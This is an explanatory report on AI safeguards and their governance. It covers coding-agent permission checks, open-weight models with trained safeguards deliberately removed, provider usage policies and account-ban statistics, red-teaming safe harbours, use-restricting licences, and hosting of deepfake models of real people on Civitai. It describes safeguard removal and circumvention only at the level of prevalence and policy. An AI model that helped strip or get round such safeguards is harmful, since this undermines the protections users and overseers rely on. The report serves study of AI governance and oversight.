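Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, it normally asked users for permission before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. About 62% of users had ever turned the checks off or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The share of sessions is the better guide to everyday behaviour, because the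 62% includes people who did it only once. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

Anthropic then made an automatic check the default safeguard, which blocks risky commands and lets the rest through. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

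These are a company's figures about its own product, and the company gains when customers let its agent work for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits the explanation that people stop reading requests they see constantly. A default that developers leave on can therefore protect them very little, and in this case switching it off may have reduced safety less than the 62% suggests.

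Developers can also remove the safeguards trained into downloadable models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed these safeguards, and found 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

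The timing suggests that convenience mattered. The number of applications began to grow faster in mid-2025, as Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command, matured. A tool that made it much easier to produce uncensored models appeared in November, after applications had begun to increase. About 43% of the applications' descriptions mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The timing alone doesn't establish that Ollama caused the faster growth, and interest in AI applications of every kind was growing too.

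Neither number shows what share of developers remove safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a closer measure, 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. But this is a share of models rather than developers. Thousands of developers may use one uncensored model, and many of the other models never had safeguards to remove.

### When switching off a default costs support

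Developers can switch off some defaults with one line of code, but they may lose legal protection by doing so. OpenAI promises to cover business customers' losses if someone sues them for copyright infringement over a model's output. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, that promise lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets more specific conditions. A customer whose product writes text must keep the filters for copyrighted text and jailbreaks switched on, instruct the model to avoid infringement, test the product for copied material and keep the results. If a claim is made, the customer must prove that it did all this.

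The copyright filter is on by default, but a developer can switch it off without breaking the contract or losing the model. Doing so gives up a kind of insurance, and whether a developer can afford that depends on its size. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year of a copyright claim that costs $400,000. The average cost is $2,000 a year, which a large company would hardly notice, so it can choose to switch the filter off. Wrenfield, a small firm, could not survive a single claim, so it will treat the filter as compulsory.

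This reasoning applies only to harms that the operator insures against. A developer who ignores a moderation flag for violence would probably keep its protection against copyright claims, because the flag is unrelated to them. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before turning off the violence filter, which is a rule in the full sense because they can't turn it off on their own. Mohanty (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support site, told a customer that only approved enterprise customers could get this exemption.

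### Documentation templates

A model card is a short document describing how a developer trained and tested a model, what the model is for and where it fails. Hugging Face encourages developers to write model cards by providing a template, training materials and a writing tool. It also displays each model's description file under the heading "Model Card", as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes, so an empty file leaves a visible gap on the page.

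*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% described the model's training, 17.4% its limitations, 15.4% its evaluation and 2.0% its environmental impact. For the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% of the cards described limitations and 47% described evaluation.

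The environmental impact section, which covers carbon emissions, shows the influence of tools most clearly. Of the 639 model cards that had this section, 542 contained text from two Hugging Face tools that build models automatically and fill in the section for the developer.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether cards affect a model's use. They chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and a Hugging Face employee, who was one of the paper's authors, wrote a detailed card for each. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

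effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without)

Researchers added model cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

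Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both batches and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, a handful of sudden successes could account for the second batch's rise. The experiment also measured downloads, not whether people used the models more safely. A card that persuaded developers not to use a model for medical advice might do a lot of good while reducing its downloads.

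Newer studies find that documentation is still patchy, though their figures are hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90%, far above the 15.4% in the earlier study. The sample was small and the method different, so the higher figure does not show that documentation has improved. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a count of 159,000 models, of which only 14% disclosed their training data and 18% gave information about bias. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) lists poor documentation among the biggest challenges for developers who build on other people's models.

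### Tools and the direction of research

Free credit can influence which models researchers study. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give outside researchers credit to use their models. The credit pays for sending a model many prompts and analysing the replies, but does not give access to the model's internals, so it favours studies of behaviour over studies of how the model works. Like donated cloud credit, it also favours the donor's products. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on what researchers study.

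Tools may also affect which ideas survive. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The best example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but training a large network takes an enormous number of multiplications, which the computers of the time did mostly one after another. Popular AI programming languages, such as LISP, suited systems built on logical rules. Neural networks therefore performed poorly, and many researchers concluded that the idea was bad.

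Graphics chips, made for video games, can do many of these multiplications at once. The main ideas behind neural networks were already decades old in 2012, when a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video stills. A year later, researchers at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

The strongest objection is that researchers also shape their tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can direct the design of hardware, and that new tools are products of whatever approach dominates a field. Once neural networks had succeeded, chip companies built processors for them, and programmers wrote PyTorch. On this view, tools mostly reinforce a choice researchers have already made. Even the main example has another explanation, since neural networks also needed large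 datasets, which hardly existed before the internet.

The objection is more convincing against the word "lottery" than against the worry behind it. Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks, but today's AI chips and frameworks are designed for them, which makes it harder for a different idea to compete. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that a good fit with existing hardware can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on what already works. It is very hard to measure whether this gain outweighs the loss, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done with equally good tools.

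## Usage policies for models reached over the internet

Developers can switch off many preset filters, but they must still follow the model provider's usage policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may and may not do with the model. Accepting the policy is a condition of having an account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, include the usage policy, and people agree to both by using the service. Developers may also have to read other documents. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) collects OpenAI's terms of use, service terms, usage policies, and sharing and publication policy to cover the company's services.

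### What the policies contain

Anthropic brought its current policy into force on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI followed on 20 November. Both companies forbid customers to develop weapons, commit fraud, break into other people's computers or sexualise children. They differ on some less extreme uses:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit stories for adults | Does not list them among its bans | Forbids them |
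| Political campaigning | Forbids it | Forbids deception and voter suppression, but not campaigning itself |
| Inferring people's emotions | Forbids it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbids it everywhere, with the same exceptions |
| Police work | Requires OpenAI's approval | Forbids suggesting decisions such as whom to arrest, but allows legal research |
| Testing the model's safeguards | Forbids "unsolicited safety testing" | Forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's authorisation |

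Wrenfield could easily break the rule on emotions without noticing. For example, its chatbot might guess from a subscriber's messages that she is sad and change its tone. Anthropic's wording, read literally, forbids this, but OpenAI's doesn't. Anthropic lists the rule under surveillance, so it may not have companion chatbots in mind, but Wrenfield can't be sure because Anthropic alone decides what its policy means.

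Providers allow some risky uses on conditions. Anthropic names 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, where a customer who uses Claude to make a recommendation about a particular person must do two things. The customer must have a qualified person with the power to change the recommendation review it before anyone relies on it, and must tell the person it concerns that AI helped produce it. The medical area includes assessing mental health, so Wrenfield's chatbot couldn't tell a subscriber that she has depression until a clinician had checked the message. A live chat leaves no time for that check, so in practice the review requirement bans such messages. The chatbot could still explain how poor sleep causes stress, which Anthropic treats as general education. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim.

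Anthropic also sets conditions for customers who connect Claude to machines that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and the machine or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed and force, whatever the model's output. OpenAI's shorter rule for high-stakes uses requires human review before a customer automates actions that materially affect people's rights, safety or access to essential services.

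Some duties concern the developer's own customers. Anthropic holds developers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other connected systems, and sets extra guidelines for products that serve minors. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) objects that such policies shift responsibility to people badly placed to bear it. It may be reasonable to blame a malicious user who spreads content about self-harm, but not a vulnerable person who asks a chatbot for help and gets a harmful reply.

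If customers break the rules, Anthropic may warn them, slow or limit their use, suspend them or close their accounts.

### What changed from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications, needed because Claude now does longer and more independent work. The company also drew on misuse it had seen in the past year. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but the rules were spread across four sections of the policy, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns.

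Some other changes altered the rules themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the old and new texts. Anthropic used to act if it "learned" that a customer had violated the policy, and now acts if it "suspects" that a customer may have. It also dropped its ban on targeting voters with personalised messages and removed automatically generated news from its list of high-risk uses. Other rules became broader. Under Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the high-risk conditions applied only when consumers saw the model's output. They now also apply to an employer that privately uses Claude to rank job applicants.

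OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarifies the company's restrictions on training rival models, its protections for minors, and its requirements for high-stakes uses. It also adds approval requirements for national security and police customers, and similar requirements for intermediaries.

OpenAI also reworded its rule on professional advice. The 2025 version, as the legal site Practice Source quoted it, barred "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The new version bars "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice. The rule now clearly applies to developers like Wrenfield and no longer seems to cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease. OpenAI didn't explain this edit in its summary.

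### How much providers' rules differ

Klyman's study is still the broadest comparison of usage policies. He collected the policies that 30 foundation model developers had in place in April 2024. Twelve of these developers released their main model for download. He read each policy line by line, listed every distinct use it prohibited, and then checked all 30 policies against the combined list of 127 uses.

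Anthropic explicitly banned 69 of these uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only six. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies. Child abuse material appeared in 21, but all 30 developers banned illegal content in general, so those that didn't list it had still prohibited it. Only seven policies mentioned weapons, seven surveillance, and four content that encourages eating disorders. Klyman suggests that the emphasis on disinformation may reflect worries about politics and reputation more than the severity of the harm.

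The differences create work for cloud companies that offer many models. Klyman measured the similarity of two policies by the share of the 127 uses that both banned or neither banned. Amazon distributed models from Anthropic and six other developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the others on less than 60% of the uses. That is not much better than chance, since two policies that banned 69 and 44 of the uses at random would agree on about 49%. Klyman counted two bans as the same only if the wording was nearly identical, which makes the policies look more different than they are. Even so, Amazon would have to check for different violations on different models, and Klyman found little evidence that companies in its position did so.

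Newer studies cover fewer companies in more detail. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares five providers and finds that four set requirements for high-risk uses, while only two prohibit surveillance, censorship and law enforcement uses. It describes the policies of Google, DeepSeek and xAI as much more minimal and broad. A developer whose product breaks one provider's rules can therefore often find another that hasn't banned it.

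Providers differ in how hard they look for violations, so a long list of bans doesn't necessarily mean strict control. Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, has separate questions on a company's enforcement methods and its enforcement statistics.

### From a flagged message to a ban

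If a Wrenfield subscriber uses the chatbot to write love letters for a romance scam, the provider receives the text from Wrenfield's account and may not know which subscriber sent it.

Providers usually begin detection by running classifiers over the traffic, and they may block a reply at once. They also take reports from the public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes this combination. Classifiers work best on openly harmful language and less well on text that looks harmless, such as a love letter. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out the same weakness for surveillance, where a customer can present a request as ordinary data analysis or code. In a case it called Peer Review, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with a tool for monitoring social media. The study notes that OpenAI gave little detail about whether its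 classifiers had worked.

If the flags suggest a pattern, the provider's staff can investigate. They might compare the account's messages over several weeks or look for other accounts with the same payment details. OpenAI has combined automated and manual monitoring since November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register their applications.

The provider then has to choose a penalty. It could warn Wrenfield, which would then have to find the scammer among its subscribers. Or it could suspend Wrenfield, which would cut off every subscriber. Wrenfield could then appeal. When Klyman wrote, Chinese rules required providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning or suspending users. The EU's AI Act required providers to disclose their usage policies, but not to enforce them.

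Anthropic publishes figures on the last two steps. The table uses figures from its reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, and the latest figures from a Chinese press article, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
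| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have increased. Its January 2026 report counts bans under all of its policies, including its rules on which countries it serves, so many of the banned accounts may not have been used for anything dangerous. The August 2025 report mentioned only the usage policy, so even the earlier figures are hard to compare.

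Anthropic judged at least 42,000 bans in early 2026 to be mistaken, but the total can't be determined from appeals because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. A scammer with hundreds of accounts will probably just open more, while an innocent customer may give up or never learn that an appeal is possible. 新智元 takes the low success rate as a sign that appeals are almost useless, but it could also mean that most of the bans were correct. An outside reviewer could estimate how many bans were mistaken by examining a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed.

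### Violations that nobody counts

These figures say nothing about the violators whom Anthropic missed. If a provider catches a share r of them, then:

accounts missed = accounts caught × (1 − r) ÷ r

A provider that bans 10,000 scammers has missed another 10,000 if it catches half of all scammers on its platform, and 90,000 if it catches a tenth. No major provider seems to have published an estimate of the share of violators it catches across its whole usage policy.

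Anthropic's reports on child abuse material show how much the number of cases found can depend on the detection method. The company reported 613 pieces of this material to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second half. In the earlier report it described matching uploads against known images, and by the later one it had added classifiers, which can also recognise new images. More users or more abuse could explain part of the increase, but better detection probably contributed too. If so, Anthropic had previously been missing much of this material.

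Threat reports describe individual cases in depth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. The company chose notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse. The cases are good evidence that serious violators use Claude and that Anthropic sometimes stops them, but because the report covers only disrupted operations, it can't show how many others continued.

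Sampling ordinary conversations avoids part of this problem, because the sample includes conversations that no system had flagged. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that share applies to the whole sample, it is about five conversations, and the count could easily have been two or ten by chance. The analysis would also miss a propagandist whose requests looked innocent. The company's figures for political use cover its consumer app, not products that other firms build on Claude.

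Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that customers whose use broke its rules had provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This estimate doesn't contradict the much different earlier figure for conversations that broke the election rules, because it measures revenue from customers who broke any rule, perhaps including money they spent on permitted work. It does show that enforcement is expensive for the provider. Anthropic warned that tighter restrictions could slow its growth, so it has a financial reason to overlook violations by customers who pay well.

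### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that American courts would enforce many of these rules. When they wrote, customers were openly breaking the rules, yet no model maker had sued a customer for damages or sought an injunction against one.

The argument starts from copyright. A copyright licence gives someone permission to do what the law would otherwise forbid. But American copyright protects work by human authors, so it mostly doesn't cover text that a model generates. Where it doesn't, the provider has nothing to license, and a customer who reuses the text in a way the terms of service forbid hasn't infringed copyright.

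The provider could sue for breach of contract instead. But federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims if they would in effect create a new kind of copyright. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover someone who finds the text on a website. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on building competing models would do even worse in court than safety rules. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

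The argument is strongest against rules about what happens to the text after it is generated, and weaker against rules about what customers may ask for, because a company can usually attach conditions to a service it sells. Even then, a provider that sued over fake reviews would struggle to prove how much money it had lost.

A provider can close an account without going to court or proving a loss, though. Wrenfield probably fears losing its model overnight more than a lawsuit that might take years. Klyman also expects companies to obey usage policies more than individuals do, because companies are more cautious about legal risk. This is plausible, but it is his judgement rather than a measurement.

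Closing an account only works against customers whom the provider can recognise if they return. Anthropic forbids banned users to come back through a new account or somebody else's, which suggests that bans sometimes fail. A ban also does not remedy harm that the customer has already caused. If courts offer little help, enforcement depends on how well the provider can detect violations and recognise returning violators.

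### Safety research and other legitimate work

Independent researchers could help measure how many violations a provider misses, by sending forbidden requests and counting how many get through, but this usually breaks the usage policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that providers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for the tests. A university or other independent body could help decide whose accounts were protected. None of the seven major developers that the paper examined gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, as Klyman also reports.

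The main objection to the proposal by Longpre and colleagues is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, they would protect only people who follow set rules on disclosure and privacy, and would let the independent body check them. Providers would not have to tolerate someone who published a working method for making a weapon.

The current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic still require advance permission for safety testing. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing makes no exception for work done in good faith. The policy's restriction on training rival models does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but the company doesn't explain how evaluation differs from safety testing. Researchers who are unsure may choose a safer topic or a model they can download.

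Requiring permission also gives the provider some control over who checks its work. PIRG's safety tests of the Kumma teddy bear led OpenAI to suspend the manufacturer, though OpenAI had apparently not requested them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* calls for regular independent audits with enough access to run large tests, partly because its own tests found replies that a count of refusals would have recorded as successes, since they sounded like refusals but still contained useful instructions.

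Security work raises a different problem, because legitimate and harmful requests can be identical. Someone who reverse-engineers a virus (takes the software apart to find out how it works) in order to stop it may send the model exactly the same code as someone who wants to improve the virus. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but its automatic safeguards may still block the work because they can't check who owns a system. Customers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and a similar programme exists for the life sciences. This helps a security company with regular work more than a volunteer who comes across a suspicious file. The programmes adjust safeguards for approved professional work, but they don't provide a safe harbour for people who test Claude itself without permission.

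### Anthropic and the US defence department

In early 2026 the US defence department, which already used Claude, demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

The department argued that the law should determine what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its spokesman denied that it wanted to use AI for either purpose. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who could rule out these uses.

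Anthropic refused to give way, and on 27 February the department designated it a supply chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). This label can keep a company out of defence contracts. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them up to six months to switch. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

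The dispute shows that a provider will sometimes uphold its policy against a very powerful customer despite the consequences. Providers have also loosened their policies. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses from its policy, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier, according to Klyman. Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor restrictions for government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

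The department gained a new supplier, but it is unclear whether its behaviour changed. No public evidence establishes that it had used Claude for either forbidden purpose, or that it later used another company's model for them. OpenAI also requires national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force, and prohibits mass domestic surveillance. The department may face similar limits if OpenAI enforces those rules strictly, but if OpenAI interprets them loosely, Anthropic's refusal may only have moved the work to another supplier. Outsiders can't tell which, because they would need records of what the department asked each model to do, and much of that work takes place on classified networks.

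## Licences and removals for models that can be downloaded

Closing an account doesn't stop a developer who has downloaded the model. If Wrenfield runs the weights on a rented computer, the company that trained them never sees the subscribers' messages and can rely only on its licence, which has little force unless somebody notices a violation and acts on it. The site that hosts the model controls only the download page.

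### Licences that forbid certain uses

An ordinary open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose, including purposes its author objects to. The standard definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires this. A use-restricting licence forbids some uses but keeps most of the other freedoms. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. BLOOM, a language model built by a large international group of researchers, came out under one in July 2022, and the image model Stable Diffusion under another the following month.

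Stable Diffusion's licence allows anyone to copy, modify and sell the model without paying. An attachment lists prohibited uses, such as breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing people or giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on whoever receives it. So if Wrenfield adapted Stable Diffusion to draw its character and put the result on Hugging Face, it would have to bind the hobbyists who downloaded it to those restrictions, and they would have to do the same for anyone they gave it to. Nobody keeps a register of these people. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but has no practical way to do this to a file on a private computer.

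These licences spread quickly at first, from 0.54% of Hugging Face repositories in September 2022 to 9.81% in January 2023. Stable Diffusion had just become very popular, people were uploading modified versions of it, and its licence obliged them to pass on the restrictions. A few decisions by the makers of popular base models may therefore explain most of the growth, since thousands of developers are unlikely to have taken up responsible licensing independently that autumn.

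*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al., 2024) puts the number of repositories with licences that forbid certain uses at around 40,000 by the end of 2023. That count doesn't show whether their share was still rising, because the number of models online was also growing fast. Some prominent developers have since dropped such restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has no such list.

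It is doubtful that a licensor could enforce these terms in court. Henderson and Lemley, who also question the terms of service for models reached over the internet, think copyright largely doesn't protect model weights. The licensor would then have to rely on contract law, which may not apply to someone who got the file from a third party.

Developers also drop some restrictions when they build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's licence replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. This figure measures licence changes, not misuse, and a developer who drops a clause may be careless and may never put the model to a forbidden use. But the next developer sees a permissive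 licence and has no reason to suspect that the original terms were stricter.

Licences probably have the most influence on companies whose lawyers read them before anyone builds a product. Licence terms will hardly deter someone intent on harassment. A hosting site's decision on whether to carry that person's model matters more.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated forum. He ran the resulting chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it with one click or try it on the page. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) quotes a graduate student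 who prompted it with harmless tweets. It produced a racial slur on the first of four attempts, and on the third it turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he found the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was still willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings about its limitations and disabled the features that let people use it without technical skill. This would have deterred casual visitors but kept the model available to researchers, who might want it for training software to recognise hate speech. Staff later blocked access completely, including for researchers. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

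In another of Gorwa and Veale's cases, Hugging Face removed a satirical model that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing, on the basis of a clause in a licence. RAIL wording makes such removals easy to justify. Stable Diffusion's licence, for instance, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and it is hard to satirise a politician without disparaging him. Such a clause is meant to govern how people use a model. When a hosting site uses it to decide which models to host, even people who would have followed the terms lose access.

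Moderators can judge a post by reading it, but a model is a file of numbers whose output depends on what the user asks for. To judge a model directly, they would have to run it and try many requests, and they could still miss the ones that reveal a problem. Gorwa and Veale distinguish two difficulties. The first is that models can contain forbidden content, because they sometimes memorise parts of their training data, such as a copyrighted picture. The second is that models are tools, which other people can use for good or bad purposes that the uploader never had in mind. A hateful post may distress its readers, but somebody can connect a hateful model to software that writes and publishes thousands of posts. A little extra training can also make a general-purpose model harmful, even if there was no bad intent behind the original.

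Moderators mostly judge a model by its name, its description and the sample images on its page, all of which the uploader controls. This became a serious weakness at Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Most of the files on it are adapters for a particular style, object or face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used the site's labels to look for models of real people. By December 2024 users had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Users also applied the tag to some people whom few would call celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar number, 33,804 adapters, under the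 site's "person of interest" flag in January 2025.

Hawkins and colleagues compared Civitai with Hugging Face by manually checking 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux. About 96% of the models of real people depicted women.

| Models of real people among those checked | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
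| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Both | 197 of 5,158 (4%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) |

The comparison is a little unfair to Civitai, because it covers only adapters there, and adapters are the usual way to copy a face. It also uses different popularity cut-offs for the two sites. But the gap is wide for both image models, and these differences probably don't explain all of it.

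Based on the written rules, one would have expected the opposite. Hugging Face's policy barred content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, and Hawkins and colleagues think that nearly all the models of real people there broke it. Civitai banned showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but did not clearly ban models of them. An uploader could therefore offer a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed. The site could not control what people did with the model after downloading it.

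Civitai also encouraged these uploads by letting users tip each other in Buzz, its virtual currency, and by running a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. Tips for the 34,439 models came to only about $1,500, so status probably mattered more than money. A small group of users uploaded a large share of the models. Of the 2,804 users who uploaded a celebrity model, about half uploaded just one, while a single user uploaded 975.

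It is uncertain how many of these models were meant for making pornography. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and relied on labels instead. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.1% had the usual tag for explicit material. Uploaders had good reason to keep such words off their pages, so the labels probably understate how many models were meant for pornography. Some descriptions were more open and, according to one, the maker had trained the model on explicit pictures.

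Civitai strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and removing between five and ten models a month. It enforced this rule actively while leaving tens of thousands of models of adult women online. The rule about minors was clear, applied to the models themselves and was backed by criminal law almost everywhere.

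This evidence is also limited because the researchers searched by name and description for models of celebrities and for two families of image model, so they could have missed disguised files. Their finding also covers only photorealistic images. In 2026, *Monet* classified 1,105 models on eight hosting sites as placing minors in sexual contexts, a category not limited to realistic images.

### Paid requests and a partial ban

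From October 2023 Civitai also ran a marketplace for paid requests, known as bounties. A user offered Buzz for a model or picture they described, and other users competed to supply it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted up to the end of January 2025. They found that 323 (6.7%) asked for a model or picture of a real person, and 289 of those were for a woman.

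On some of these pages, Civitai displayed a notice that limited users to non-commercial, "work-safe" images and gave the person concerned a way to have the request removed. The notice was missing from 14.4% of the ordinary requests for real people and from 41.7% (10 of 24) of the explicit ones. With so few cases, the underlying rate for explicit requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

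In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued, and that some were still on the site when the paper was written. They don't compare the number of new requests before and after the ban, so the ban may still have reduced them substantially.

The ban applied only to paid requests for new models, so users could still upload and download celebrity models until Civitai extended the ban to the rest of the site in May 2025. In December 2024, four months after the ban on requests, users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models, more than in any earlier month that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

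### Pressure from payment companies

Journalists had been reporting on sexual deepfakes made with Civitai's models since 2023. The site changed its policy in 2025, when its payment processors objected.

Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, have their own rules about which businesses they serve, partly because banks and card networks can penalise them for serving certain kinds. Without inspecting any models, a processor can threaten to stop handling a model-hosting site's payments unless the site removes certain material. This gives the processor influence over developers it has no dealings with.

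In April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes after pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money with content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. In May it banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as payment processors.

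The timing fits both explanations. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in the United States on 19 May. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, a federal crime. Wagner and Cetinic observe that Civitai presented the ban mainly as complying with regulation, rather than acknowledging an ethical problem.

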